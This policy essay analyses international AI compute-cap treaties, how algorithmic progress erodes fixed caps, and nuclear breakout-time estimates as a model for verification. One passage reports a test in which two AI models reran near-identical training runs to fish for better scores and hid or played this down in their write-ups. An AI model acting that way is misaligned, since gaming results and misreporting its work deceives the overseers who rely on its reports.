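*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, recommends a different agreement, called Plan A. The group thinks AI companies could build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop all new training, then resume under joint regulation after long negotiations. The plan's defining pause comes later and lasts longer. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the two countries halt frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. They may keep advancing before the 2035 halt, but Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview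 about the plan, report that it limits compute growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits.

Plan A's chip controls resemble MIRI's. *Introducing Plan A* lists joint control over the supply of new chips, shared knowledge of where all existing chips are, and data centers that each side can audit. The two proposals differ most over research. MIRI would ban dangerous research, while Plan A would make AI research public. As *total research transparency would be nice* explains, everyone could see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Governments that disliked some line of work would then discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

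Openness would make it much easier to notice forbidden research and to judge how close a rival is to the agreed level. It would also give a violator the best available methods, so a secret project would need chips but few new ideas. Under MIRI's draft, a secret project would have to make its own discoveries but would be harder for other governments to detect.

Plan A's stopping point is closer than MIRI's to what people fear, but it is harder to recognize. Two governments can agree on what a limit of 10²⁴ operations means, but they could easily disagree about whether a model surpasses human scientists in every field, especially if one of them would benefit from another six months of training. The plan would give both sides the same evidence, which helps only if they also have a way to settle what it means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half of a deal because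 it goes into great detail on making compute visible to governments but contains no procedures for making decisions.

### Rules that let training continue

Daley examines an agreement that is less demanding than either plan. Parties could exceed the threshold if they declared the training run and accepted monitoring. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if it found a discrepancy. Daley does not propose a figure for the threshold.

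Each side gets warning. Daley thinks this could appeal to governments that expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to warn anyone. Cheating is less tempting than it would be under a ban, because a party can have the same model legally and gains only secrecy by hiding it.

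Daley's agreement does not require anyone to stop, but the parties would have to agree on the same definitions that a ceiling needs. MIRI's plan for reaching its full agreement in stages also begins with transparency and confidence-building.

Existing laws use compute in a similar way. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may also contest the presumption. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents,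 and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

Neither law prohibits training runs, however large. They use thresholds to determine who has to do the paperwork, so setting one somewhat too high or too low does limited harm. In a treaty that capped training compute, the same error could prohibit harmless research or permit a dangerous model. Both laws also rely largely on developers to count their own compute, and rival governments would not accept self-reported counts from each other.

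### How far back the limits reach

The table below compares these thresholds with the compute used to train some well-known models. The middle column gives the number of H100s needed to do the training in 100 days, under the same assumptions as the 29,000-chip example above. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Threshold or model |
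|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | MIRI: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²³ | 29 | MIRI: ceiling for post-training |
| 3 × 10²³ | 90 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | MIRI: ceiling for new training |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 720 | PaLM (Google, 2022) |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 870 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | EU: duties begin |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | California: duties begin |
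| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) |

Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models. If the compute used in the largest runs has kept doubling every six months since Grok 4, it reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. That is more than 3,000 times MIRI's ceiling and about 30 times California's threshold. The table omits Plan A and Daley's agreement because Plan A's pause depends on capability and Daley does not specify a figure.

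MIRI's ceiling would limit new training runs to roughly 2021 levels of compute, between those of GPT-3 and PaLM. The loss of capability would be much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 used about as much compute as PaLM but was far more capable because training methods had improved. The ceiling applies only to new training, so everyone could keep using models that existed when the agreement took effect.

The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training may matter more than the better-known ceiling, because if the best models of 2026 remain in use, the quickest way to a stronger one is to train them further. DeepSeek made R1, its first widely used reasoning model, by training V3 further. MIRI's rounded totals are 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which suggests that the extra training took several times what the draft would allow.

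## Why a fixed compute cap weakens over time

A compute cap limits capability only as long as a given amount of training compute produces about the same capability. This holds at any one time. When a developer trains models of several sizes with the same methods and data, capability rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Over several years, however, the same amount of compute comes to produce more capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, so a cap that permitted one would permit the other. Yet gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

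Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for much of it.

### What a fixed cap permits after three years

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by a factor r each year. After t years, a cap of C FLOP permits a model as capable as one that would have needed

C × rᵗ

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at C FLOP, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of r each year. After t years, a run at the cap could match one that would have needed C × rᵗ FLOP with the methods in use when the cap began. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to C ÷ rᵗ.

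The usual value for r used to be 3, from a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that covered only pretraining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still used it. An r of 3 compounds to a factor of 27 over three years. A developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then reach a capability that would have required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more compute than was used to train GPT-4. Keeping the permitted capability constant would require lowering the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

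Most newer estimates are higher. After reviewing the evidence in 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI put the best guess at 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had estimated 6×. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6×, but that figure holds data and model size fixed, so it leaves out some of what developers could do under a cap. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches 60× as a weighted average over several capability levels, though its author's overall guess is 20×.

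The table applies these estimates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the time until a model that initially takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train takes only 10²².

| Estimate | r per year | Cap's worth after 3 years (FLOP) | Cap needed to hold capability constant (FLOP) | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 9.8 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 |
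| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2.0 |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |

The last column matters because monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP in MIRI's draft. A cluster of 16 H100s, which is too small to require registration, can do that much training in about 18 days at 40 percent of peak speed, or in about a week on MIRI's more optimistic assumptions. Lowering the cap below 10²² FLOP achieves little unless governments also monitor smaller clusters.

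The estimates differ so much because developers rarely publish their training compute. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. They had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so r = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives 4, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20.

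The best models in the same data improved by about 0.55 points a year on this capability scale. The data suggest that with compute held constant, they would still have improved by about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 points apart. By the central estimate, a fixed cap would therefore increase the time needed for a jump of that size from about two years to three and a half, which would substantially delay progress but not stop it.

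### Whether a cap would slow algorithmic progress

All these estimates come from years when training compute was growing quickly. Some improvements mainly help large models, so a cap might slow the progress that weakens it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. For the same performance, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. On this account, developers got much of their measured progress by scaling up a few ideas, and a cap would stop them from scaling further. However, the experiments went no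 higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for large models is a very long extrapolation.

New ideas may also need large experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team's review of past advances published by Epoch AI, found that the most important ones had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Under a cap, nobody could test which ideas still work at large scale.

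Better data may not be subject to the same limit. Epoch AI thinks data could account for most of the measured progress, and observes that models had recently kept improving for a year with little growth in training compute. That year is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a cap, though companies could still run large experiments. A cap would probably bring r below 10, but it seems unlikely to bring r close to 1, especially if developers could still run any number of experiments below the cap.

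### Getting more from permitted models

Developers can also raise capability without a large training run by using more compute at inference, which doesn't count toward a cap on training. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and an operator can let it work for longer or have it make many attempts and keep the best one.

Ho and colleagues find that every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also find that progress nearly doubled in speed during 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, but the change seems to have begun some months before the first reasoning models appeared. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the inference price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew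 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous result takes enough inference, it will need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That is true, but inspectors would then have to judge how people use permitted models, and one attraction of a training cap is that it spares them this task. The argument fails once a model is dangerous in ordinary use, because a few chips are enough to run it.

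Developers can also get around the cap through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. This takes much less compute than training from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT model with about 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation mostly helps developers catch up, because it does not by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. But under an agreement like MIRI's, the best models of 2026 would remain in use, and developers could distill them into new models with far less compute than the cap allows. Analysts usually leave the teacher's compute out of the new model's total. A treaty would have to specify whether to count it, and counting it might put every model distilled from a pre-agreement teacher over the limit.

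Developers can move beyond the current frontier by further training existing models. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, individual post-training improvements have often raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would therefore also weaken over time. There is little public data on how fast, because companies disclose even less about post-training compute than about pretraining compute.

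AI systems are learning to do post-training themselves. PostTrainBench tests whether AI agents can post-train other models. The top score reported in *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) rose from 9.9 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent for its Opus 4.6 in about six months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*).

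### AI systems that speed up AI research

If AI speeds up research on training methods, r itself will rise. Doubling the pace of efficiency gains would square r, raising it from 3 to 9, because each year would bring two years of threefold gains. After three years, a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could then achieve what would have required 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80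 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records of algorithmic efficiency for seven problems, including chess engines, image recognition and the training of a small language model. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, although language models had contributed to two.

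*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026 to see whether models could invent a training method without human help. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, with no internet access. Each model had to devise a new post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

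Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of them, but it slowed training considerably and seems to have copied older methods. After adjusting for training time and excluding improvements outside the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they hid or played this down in their write-ups. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match SDPO's results, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training.

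The findings from METR and Epoch AI are compatible because Anthropic still has human researchers working with its models, while Epoch AI removed the people. Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder. A government trying to get around a compute cap could employ researchers, so the case with human researchers is more relevant.

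The small scale of Epoch AI's test is also a problem for a cap. If the GPUs were H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, 3,000 GPU-hours come to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Sixteen chips could do that much computation in eight days. A better-designed AI researcher could therefore run a project of this size without an inspector's approval.

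Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but also had more compute. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies compute as a possible bottleneck once agents overcome their current lack of creativity and judgment. An agreement that also limited total research compute would therefore slow automated research more than a cap on single training runs alone, and larger projects would be harder to hide.

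Governments could also restrict algorithmic research directly, as MIRI proposes. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks they would need at least some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may also keep them out of classified research programs. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so even a ban that prevents new discoveries would leave developers with the methods they already know.

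### Lowering the cap

The remaining remedy is to keep lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and acknowledge that models trained at the cap would otherwise grow more capable. The parties could agree on a schedule in advance or let a technical body set each new cap.

A schedule is simple, but it has to assume a value for r. Suppose the parties cut the cap to a third of its level each year and r turns out to be 10. After three years, the cap would permit 37 times as much as intended. If r were only 1.6, the cap would be nearly 7 times tighter than necessary, and companies would have good reason to complain.

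A technical body could correct such errors if it noticed them in time. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly they could detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress from benchmark scores. Their method usually took two to three months, and it raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations with no speedup. The body would have less evidence, since there would be fewer new models to test and some research would be secret.

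The cap also has to fall before someone trains a dangerous model, because a lower cap does nothing about a model that already exists. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Any decision to lower the cap therefore has to be based on a forecast, which the other side may dispute.

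A limit that changes on a fixed schedule can probably still be a line both sides recognize. "The cap falls by two-thirds every January" is a single rule, and both governments can work out years ahead what it will require, without arguing over each new number. But if the schedule proves wrong, the parties have to choose a new rate, and they face Schelling's problem again because no rate between 2 and 50 stands out from the others. The best evidence for choosing one would come from the companies' most closely guarded methods. A developer with better methods also gets more capability from the same compute, so each party may suspect that a proposed figure favors the other.

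If the old cap stays in force during a deadlock, either side can weaken the agreement by not approving a new one. An automatic reduction that can be suspended only if both sides agree would prevent this. It would not solve the problem of small clusters, because monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips as the cap falls.

### When the limits should end

A cap that can last only some years needs a purpose and a way to decide when that purpose has been served. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how an agreement on such a cap should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and accepts that the cap would not by itself pause AI development. A "relaxation condition" is anything that triggers an increase in the cap, and a "termination condition" ends the agreement permanently.

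Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight cases, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied party may leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in descending order of importance:

- accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks whether the risk has really fallen;
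- preservation of sovereignty, so that governments keep a way out;
- verifiability;
- precedent.

Conditions for lifting the limits that are easy to verify tend to be poor measures of risk. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the level of risk, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the most accurate condition, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the danger, and expects governments to balk if the council weighs the risks differently from them. Waiting for a period without serious AI incidents would be easier to check. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a good record with weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

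Finke proposes postponing the decision by applying the limits for five years while a new organization works out conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on them within that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest recent builder took to complete a frontier data center. Finke includes this exit in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would drop it if no such country existed.

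The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows, but five years is a long time to keep a cap fixed. If r is 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then allow what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, and if r is 10, what took 10²⁹. The cap would have weakened long before anyone voted on it, so the first phase would need scheduled reductions. The deadlock rule also favors governments that want to leave, because an extension requires agreement and any of them could let the five years run out without violating anything.

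## How breakout time would be defined

Each party to a compute cap will want to know how much warning it would get if another party broke the cap. Nuclear negotiators measure this with breakout time, which is how long a party would need to reach a specified prohibited result after it starts violating the limit. If breakout takes twelve months and the other parties need four months to carry out a response, they have eight months, called the response window, to detect the violation.

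Breakout time depends heavily on which result the parties specify. Collecting enough uranium for one bomb, building the bomb and fitting it to a missile are separate steps, and a state could need a year or more to get from one to the next.

### From kilograms to deadlines

The IAEA begins with a "significant quantity," the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make an explosive device. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 percent enrichment. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in the device. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

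The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Its 2001 glossary sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity has gone missing, and these goals roughly follow the conversion times:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
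| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built every plant it needs, practiced with dummy parts and tested the non-nuclear components. Even so, the detection goal for metal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could in principle finish its parts before inspectors noticed the loss. The IAEA presumably inspects monthly rather than more often to limit cost. It also accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

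Inspectors aim to sample enough items to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss where they want high assurance, and a 20 percent chance where low assurance is enough. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. They also plan separately for a state that takes a significant quantity all at once and one that takes it a little at a time. A compute agreement would likewise have to cover both a single large forbidden run and a series of small ones.

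### How the Iran deal bought a year

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was an attempt to lengthen one country's breakout time by treaty. The text, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, limited three quantities:

- Centrifuges: Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its first-generation machines, the IR-1, for ten years.
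- Enrichment level: Iran could not enrich above 3.67 percent for fifteen years.
- Stockpile: Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level, also for fifteen years.

The limits had to work together, because most of the effort in enrichment comes early. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A country with a large stockpile at 20 percent could therefore reach 90 percent quickly even with few centrifuges, and a country with enough centrifuges could start from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

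In its simplest form, the estimate is a division:

breakout time = (work needed − work already done on the stockpile) ÷ (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, depending on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. The permitted stockpile would have saved Iran about 900. A common estimate for the IR-1 is 0.9 units a year, so a rough calculation gives

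(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

Official estimates require more judgment, because analysts have to guess how quickly operators could rearrange the centrifuges for higher enrichment, how many machines would break, and how much material they would waste. The Arms Control Association cites a newspaper report that the United States ran its own set of IR-1s to check its assumptions. The association puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before an interim deal in 2013 and about twelve months under the JCPOA.

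Other provisions protected the assumptions behind that figure. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring, stop enriching at its second plant, Fordow, and limit its research on more advanced centrifuges. The IAEA would monitor the production of centrifuge parts for twenty years and of uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five.

### What the year left out

The one-year estimate covered the time to accumulate enough uranium gas for one bomb, but not the time to turn it into a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that weaponization would also take about a year. They assumed that Iran could do both kinds of work at once, so the total was still about one year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave six months for the uranium and two years for a bomb. In 2023,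 America's top general said a weapon would take "several months", but he did not explain his assumptions.

The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* calls that route a "sneak-out." The calculation excludes a secret plant's output, which is why the JCPOA also gave inspectors access to undeclared sites. The association adds that a state would be unlikely to risk so much for a single untested bomb, and material for several would take longer to produce.

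Negotiators knew the measure was incomplete. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time was useful for structuring the negotiations over enrichment and for "selling" the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, said the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response. So the negotiators picked the part of a weapons program they could calculate and worked backward from the time they wanted.

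The limits were due to loosen even if everyone complied. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington research group, calculated from Iran's confidential enrichment plan that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13.

### What became of it

The United States left the deal in 2018 while Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. By March 2022 the American estimate was as little as a week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week." Up to 2020, at least, Iranian officials notified the IAEA before each step, and they offered to reverse the steps in return for sanctions relief, so Iran was not rushing to build a bomb.

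The buffer was designed for a sudden violation and did little against a slow, open one. Other governments saw nearly everything and had years to respond, but they could not agree with Iran on restoring the limits. By the end of this period, State Department officials said that even a return to the old limits would leave breakout time below a year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges.

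Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and struck the country again in 2026. The IAEA's last accounting included about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, and Iran's foreign minister says the stockpile is under rubble. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" that month. Without inspections, outsiders have no reliable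 figures for the stockpile or the centrifuges, so any public estimate of breakout time is now largely guesswork.

### Four choices in an AI definition

A breakout estimate for AI would need the same kind of definition, though each part is harder to settle. The parties would have to agree on a starting point, an end point, the resources available to the violator, and how confident they want to be in the estimate.

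Breakout time for AI would be measured from the best set of models the violator already has, whereas for uranium it is measured from a stockpile that inspectors can weigh. Under MIRI's draft, that set would include every model developed before the agreement. It would also include the intermediate copies that developers save during training. A developer could stop a permitted run just below the ceiling, keep the file, and continue from it after breaking the agreement. Any party could start from at least the open-weight models, since it could download them even after deleting its own.

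The resources include chips, electricity, researchers and the AI systems that help them. The JCPOA's estimate covered only declared plants, and an AI estimate that covered only declared chips would have the same gap. The parties would do better to calculate one figure for a government that expels the inspectors and uses every chip in the country, and another for a government that keeps its declared data centers within the limits while training a model on hidden chips. Expelling the inspectors would be faster but obvious, whereas training on hidden chips might go unnoticed.

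The level of confidence matters because a breakout time is a forecast. A government planning its defense would want to know the shortest plausible time, while a company objecting to the limits would probably quote the average. When the State Department estimated how long Iran would need to build the weapon itself, it used what officials considered the fastest reasonable path. A treaty could adopt a similar rule, such as requiring the time to be long enough in nine cases out of ten. But nobody has the data to calculate that probability for the most important AI estimates.

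The end point of breakout time could be the completion of a prohibited training run, the development of a dangerous capability, or the moment when a violator's model surpasses the best model the agreement permits.

### Finishing a prohibited run

Completing a prohibited run is the easiest end point to calculate. If a run takes C operations, the time is

T = C ÷ (N × p × u)

where N is the number of chips, p is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is utilization, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Operations play the part of separative work, and chips play the part of centrifuges. If the violator continues from a saved model, C covers only the operations still to be done.

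With p at 10¹⁵ and u at 0.4, as in the earlier examples, 100,000 H100-equivalents need

10²⁴ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours,

to reach MIRI's ceiling for new training. The table gives the time for other clusters and for two other thresholds, MIRI's limit on post-training (10²³) and the level at which California's duties begin (10²⁶).

| H100-equivalents | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
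|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Training a useful model would take longer than 42 minutes because training steps must run in sequence, large clusters break down, and engineers need time to prepare the data and code. But a violator could do much of the preparation in advance without breaking a limit on training runs. The short times in the table mean that the run itself would give inspectors almost no warning.

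A cap on training runs therefore gives almost no breakout time if it leaves large clusters in place. It resembles an Iran deal that limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and let Iran install as many centrifuges as it liked. The formula can also be turned around to find how many chips a party could have if the others wanted a year's warning:

N = C ÷ (T × p × u)

The limit on a country's total stock would be about 80 H100-equivalents for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 8,000 for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. No country with a serious AI industry would cut its stock that far, because it also needs the chips for inference.

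A long breakout time therefore depends mostly on controlling the chips. For undeclared chips, a cap on cluster size can lengthen it, as MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would. The total number of undeclared chips also matters, since someone who could link 60 such clusters efficiently would need only a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. For declared chips, the breakout time depends on how long an owner would need to free them from any supervision or locks the agreement imposes, and the formula does not include that delay.

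The result is also sensitive to assumptions that look minor. Under MIRI's more optimistic assumptions about speed, the estimate for sixteen chips falls from five years to two, and a prudent inspector would use the shorter time.

Post-training deserves more attention than the limit on new training runs. A cluster of sixteen H100s, small enough to escape registration, could exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. It would not have enough memory to train the largest models in the ordinary way, but it could handle many smaller ones. The five years that the draft appears to guarantee apply only to training from scratch, which a violator with a downloaded model would have no reason to do.

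### If the violator has to build first

A party without a suitable cluster would also need time to build one. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks using satellite images and permits. According to Finke, the shortest planned time for a site drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months, and the shortest completed construction of a frontier facility took about four months.

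These figures suggest that construction could add between four months and a few years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a new gigawatt site, construction would account for nearly all of the breakout time. At the power per chip used earlier, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s, which would finish the run in about four days.

However, the longer construction times are a poor guide to what a violator would need. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires about 40 megawatts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than a month on 1,000 chips, which use less than 1.5 megawatts and could fit in an existing warehouse or factory. The published timelines also come mainly from American companies building as openly and as large as they can, so they are weak evidence of how long a government would take to convert a building in secret.

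Breakout time also depends on when the count begins. If an agreement restricts chips but not buildings, a government can build a data center and install its power and cooling without violating the agreement. Its breakout time would then begin when the chips arrived. The JCPOA avoided some of this problem by restricting the manufacture of centrifuges as well as their use. A compute agreement could similarly require parties to declare any new site with the power and cooling for a large cluster.

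### Reaching a dangerous capability

Defining breakout time as the time needed to reach a dangerous capability would directly address what concerns governments. Similarly, the time needed to build a working nuclear bomb would be more informative than the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium gas for one.

Breakout time is hard to define for AI because there is no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA can set that quantity at 25 kilograms for uranium because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs, and the amount in a simple bomb stays about the same. Any such figure for training compute would be a guess, and it would fall over time as training methods improved.

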